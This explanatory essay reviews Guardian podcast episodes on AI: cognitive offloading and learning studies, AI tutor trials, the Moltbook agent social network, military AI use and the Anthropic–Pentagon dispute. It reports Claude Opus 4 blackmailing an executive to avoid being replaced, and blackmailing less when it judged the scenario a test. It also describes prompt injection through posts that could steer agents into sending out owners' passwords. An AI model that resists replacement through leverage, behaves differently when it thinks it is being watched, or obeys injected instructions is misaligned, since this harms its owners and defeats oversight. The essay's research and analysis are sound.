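Delusions affect a small minority of users. The Guardian's *Is AI making us stupid?* (2025), released on 2 December, considered a harm that could affect almost anyone who uses AI. Sample presented the episode, with contributions from Finlay and Sam Gilbert, a professor of neuroscience at University College London. They discussed whether AI could affect people's ability to tackle difficult problems and think critically.

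Gilbert studies cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the mind, such as a note, a phone or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. His experiments mostly concern reminders. In *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores* (2022), Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert asked people to remember which numbered circles to drag to the left of a screen and which to the right. Circles on one side earned ten times as much money as those on the other. In half the rounds people could set reminders, and they mostly did so for the valuable circles.

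The reminders improved their memory for the valuable circles by 18% and for the low-value ones by 27%. Memory for the low-value circles improved even among people who had set no reminders for them, presumably because they had more attention to spare. But when the researchers took the reminders away, people remembered the low-value circles better than the valuable ones. They had never properly memorised the valuable circles because they had relied on the reminders, but they had not become worse at remembering.

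People also offload more than they need to. In *Optimal use of reminders* (2020), Gilbert and colleagues let participants choose between a full reward for each item they remembered unaided and a smaller reward for each item they remembered with reminders. Suppose someone remembers 60% of items unaided, at 10 points each, and all of them with reminders. They would earn more with reminders only if each item was then worth more than 6 points. Participants tended to choose reminders even when they would have earned more without them, partly because they underestimated their own memories. Advice about which option would earn more removed this bias towards reminders.

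These results don't apply directly to chatbots, because a reminder only gives back what someone put into it, whereas a chatbot can supply the idea, the argument and the wording.

### Doing less work and losing an ability

Six weeks before the episode, the Guardian published Sophie McBain's *Are we living in a golden age of stupidity?* (2025), which drew on a study by Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT. The article also mentioned that test scores were falling in developed countries, but according to Slashdot's summary they peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

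For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first essay, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from what they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

This shows that people did less mental work on the essay, as one would expect when a chatbot did much of it, but not that they had become less able to write one. A fourth session came closer to testing that, because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their connectivity was weaker than that of people who had worked unaided throughout, but only 18 people took part, and the unaided writers had already had more practice writing without help.

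Surveys have the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically on a task, while those who trusted their own skills more reported thinking more critically. Gerlich surveyed 666 people for *AI Tools in Society* (2025) and found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.68) between AI use and critical thinking. Neither study followed people over time, so people who think less critically may simply be more inclined to use AI.

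To find out whether people who use AI have lost an ability, or failed to gain one, researchers have to test them without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on maths practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with a version designed to give hints scored 127% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

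Shen and Tamkin found a similar result among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar coding tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

These people were learning something new, and there is less evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop, and the AI was an image-analysis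 tool, not a chatbot.

### Trials of AI tutors

Judging by the Guardian's episode descriptions, the programme had not devoted an episode to AI in schools by February 2026, and this one came closest. Three randomised trials reported later in 2026 suggest that the answer to its question depends a good deal on how people use the tool.

Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores there by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most, so such a tutor could widen gaps between pupils even as it helps the class as a whole.

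Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, a trial with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. One possible reason is that teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas students with open access can use a tutor to avoid the hard part of the work. The two trials also differed in country, age group and subject, so this is only a guess. A better test would give students in the same course the same tutor, with and without a teacher directing its use.

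The third trial, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, compared versions of the learning site Khan Academy with and without an AI tutor. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low reported small gains that were about the same with both versions. The students rarely used the tutor, so it had little chance to help or harm their thinking.

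## 2026: bots talking to each other, and AI in war

Finlay's earlier chatbot episodes were mainly about what happens when people use them. Her episode of 12 February 2026, *What bots talk about when they think humans aren't listening*, was about chatbots writing to each other. Aisha Down, who covers AI for the Guardian, told her about Moltbook, a social media site for AI assistants that had opened in late January. Some of the bots had been complaining about their owners and apparently plotting an uprising, and excited observers were announcing the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. Finlay asked Down what the site really revealed about AI and people.

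Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. According to BBC Science Focus's *The world's first AI-only social media is seriously weird*, the bots' topics range from the existence of god to how their day at work is going. People can read the posts but are not supposed to write any.

### How an AI agent comes to post

The "users" are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions, such as posting online, as well as write replies. In UVA Today's *Is a new AI social media platform the start of a robotic uprising?*, the data scientist Mona Sloane explained that humans deploy the agents, which then engage with each other without human intervention. It is easy to forget the human role when reading the posts.

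Many owners used OpenClaw, a free program that runs on a person's own computer. The owner connects it to a model such as Claude or GPT, describes the agent's personality and job, and gives it Moltbook's instructions for registering and posting. The software then runs the agent at regular intervals, each time giving the model the owner's description, some saved notes and a selection of recent posts, much as a companion app supplies a character and earlier chats. Unlike in a companion app, the model's output can include a command to publish a reply, which the software carries out. Other agents then read the reply.

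If an owner describes an agent as a weary servant who dreams of freedom, the agent may then read a post like one quoted in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026): "For too long, humans used us as slaves. Now, we wake up." The agent is very likely to continue with a speech about liberation, since people have been writing stories in which robots make such speeches for a century. The next agent reads two of these speeches and is even more likely to produce a third. This escalation resembles the one Morrin's team described between chatbots and deluded users, but with another chatbot in the user's place.

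Readers also see an unrepresentative selection of posts. If agents wrote 100,000 posts and one in a thousand called for revolution, people would have 100 alarming posts to share, and few would share the other 99,900.

### How much of the uprising was human

Elon Musk said Moltbook showed the very early stages of the singularity. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also impressed at first and compared the site to science fiction about AI taking off. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns AI could wipe out humanity, then looked into three of the most widely shared screenshots. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Three is a tiny sample, but these screenshots had helped persuade people that something extraordinary was happening.

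In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure human involvement more systematically from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but a person who keeps prompting it will disturb the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. For made-up gaps of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 hours, the result is about 0.02. For gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours, it is about 1.5, which looks much more like a person who posts several times in one sitting and then sleeps.

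Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena to their origins and found none that had clearly begun with an agent acting alone. Three came from accounts with irregular timing and one from an account with a mixed pattern, while the accounts behind the other two had posted too little to classify. Timing is an imperfect sign of independence, because an independent agent would look irregular if its computer kept losing its connection, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following its owner's instruction to start a religion.

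The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, so outsiders could read private messages, take over accounts and edit posts. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. The site had no way of checking that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a few lines of code. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem, but posts from before then are poor evidence of what any AI wrote.

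The agents' owners faced a different danger, because a language model receives its instructions and the posts it reads as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Someone could therefore use a post to tell any agent that reads it to send its owner's passwords to a particular address. Developers train models to ignore such commands, but the training doesn't always work. An agent with access to its owner's email or bank account could do a lot of damage this way without rebelling.

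Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, called the site "digital theatre", with agents promoting cryptocurrencies and founding religions. That description seems about right for the content. The science writer Joelle Renstrom (2026) was more troubled by the time people spent on it, which she thought they could have spent with and for each other. If Wiz's count of owners is right, though, the number of people running agents was small by social media standards. Renstrom also described a spin-off site where bots hired one another and gambled at their own casino. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook in March.

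### What a post shows about a model's aims

A genuine post by an agent shows that its model can produce that text when given particular instructions and posts to read. It doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal or would pursue the same goal in another setting. The same model might write an equally passionate defence of humanity if its owner had described it as a loyal butler.

To learn more, researchers have to control what the model reads and give it a chance to act. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did both in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55%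 of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but only about 7% when it concluded that it was a test.

This is stronger evidence than a post, because the model chose a harmful action that no one had asked for. But its behaviour depended heavily on how it interpreted the situation. On Moltbook, an agent might treat the forum as a real conspiracy, a game or collaborative fiction, and a reader of the post cannot tell which.

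Role-play can be harmful, because an agent that writes in character can also use its tools in character. If it deletes a file while imitating a film, the file is still lost. Records of what agents did with their owners' accounts would therefore be more informative than their manifestos.

### Stokel-Walker on AI in war

In Finlay's next AI episode, *Does Trump want to wage an AI-powered war?*, released on 3 March, she spoke for 16 minutes to the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker. The US had reportedly used AI in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and in planning the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at the end of February. The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic ended at the same time as the Iran strikes, and the government quickly signed a contract with OpenAI. Stokel-Walker considered this a dangerous turning point.

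The two operations and the break with Anthropic are on the public record, but AI's contribution to the operations is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the Maduro operation through Palantir, a data-analysis company. It later reported that US commanders had used Claude during the attack on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?* (2026), an American radio segment with the journalist Karen Hao, described the uses of AI in that war as unprecedented.

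A language model can search thousands of intercepted messages and reports for references to a building, summarise them and draft a list of possible targets. Officers can then check the list and decide what to do. The news reports do not show that Claude decided to attack anyone, or that either operation would have failed without AI, although the Guardian wrote that the White House had used it "to effect regime change".

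Meaningful human approval depends on having enough time to review each target. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and 95% of them are correct, leaving 50 mistakes. An officer who spends half an hour on each target needs 500 hours. At two minutes each, the review takes about 33 hours, but two minutes may be too short to notice that the model has misread a report or fabricated a detail. In this invented example, a human could approve every strike while AI did most of the deciding.

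### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the Guardian, the relationship ended over concerns that the military was using Claude for purposes Anthropic had prohibited. The public argument was mostly about what the contract should allow in future. Anthropic would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It did not object to military work in general, and Claude was already running on classified networks.

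Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI can now combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a private company having a say in military operations. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander can't easily stop mid-operation to ask whether a supplier approves.

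If the Pentagon didn't intend to do either thing, one explanation for its refusal to rule them out is that the two sides disagreed about what existing rules prevent. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a later defence secretary could change it. Anthropic wanted a promise that would still hold if the policy changed, and the Pentagon didn't want to give one, largely because it would be bound in that way.

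Pentagon officials would probably reject the title of WBUR's radio programme about the dispute, *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), because they regard the law and their own policies as guardrails. One of the programme's guests, Heather Roff, wrote the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI in 2019.

In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Amodei had already pointed out that officials were threatening both to call Claude a security risk and to compel Anthropic to supply it because it was essential. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in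 Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI said its own contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract also allowed use for all lawful purposes, and critics argued that its limits mostly restated existing law. Within days, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans.

AI was helping armed forces find targets well before 2026. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2017, and in 2024 journalists reported that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Any turning point would more likely be the addition of general-purpose language models, which are newer and can work with almost any kind of document.

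Stokel-Walker's judgment is easier to defend as a point about who sets the limits on military AI. A company refused two uses of its product, the government tried to punish it, and a competitor replaced it almost at once, which other suppliers will have noticed. One company's refusal can't prevent a use of AI if another company will permit it, so anyone who wants firm limits, whichever side they took in this dispute, would do better to seek them in legislation.

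### Data centres and other AI episodes

Sample presented several of the year's other AI episodes. In April he and Down discussed Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He covered robots in May, then AI surveillance at work and AI-assisted bioweapons in October. He presented the live episode with Michael Safi, recorded on 3 September, about how AI is reshaping our minds.

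Finlay spoke to Down again on 27 August, in an episode called "Everyone hates datacentres. Do we really need them?" They discussed the backlash against the noisy, unsightly buildings that house AI companies' computers, and the Guardian asked whether local communities could resist as the government promoted rapid growth. Communities in England have some power through their councils, which rule on planning applications, but ministers can overturn a refusal and have done so for large data centres.

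Ordinary chatbot questions account for a small part of AI's electricity use. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would need a steady supply of about 10 megawatts, whereas a single large AI data centre can draw hundreds. Training new models, generating video and running agents take far more computing than a short reply. An agent may run its model dozens of times to finish one task, and the agents on Moltbook used electricity every time they started up to read each other's posts.
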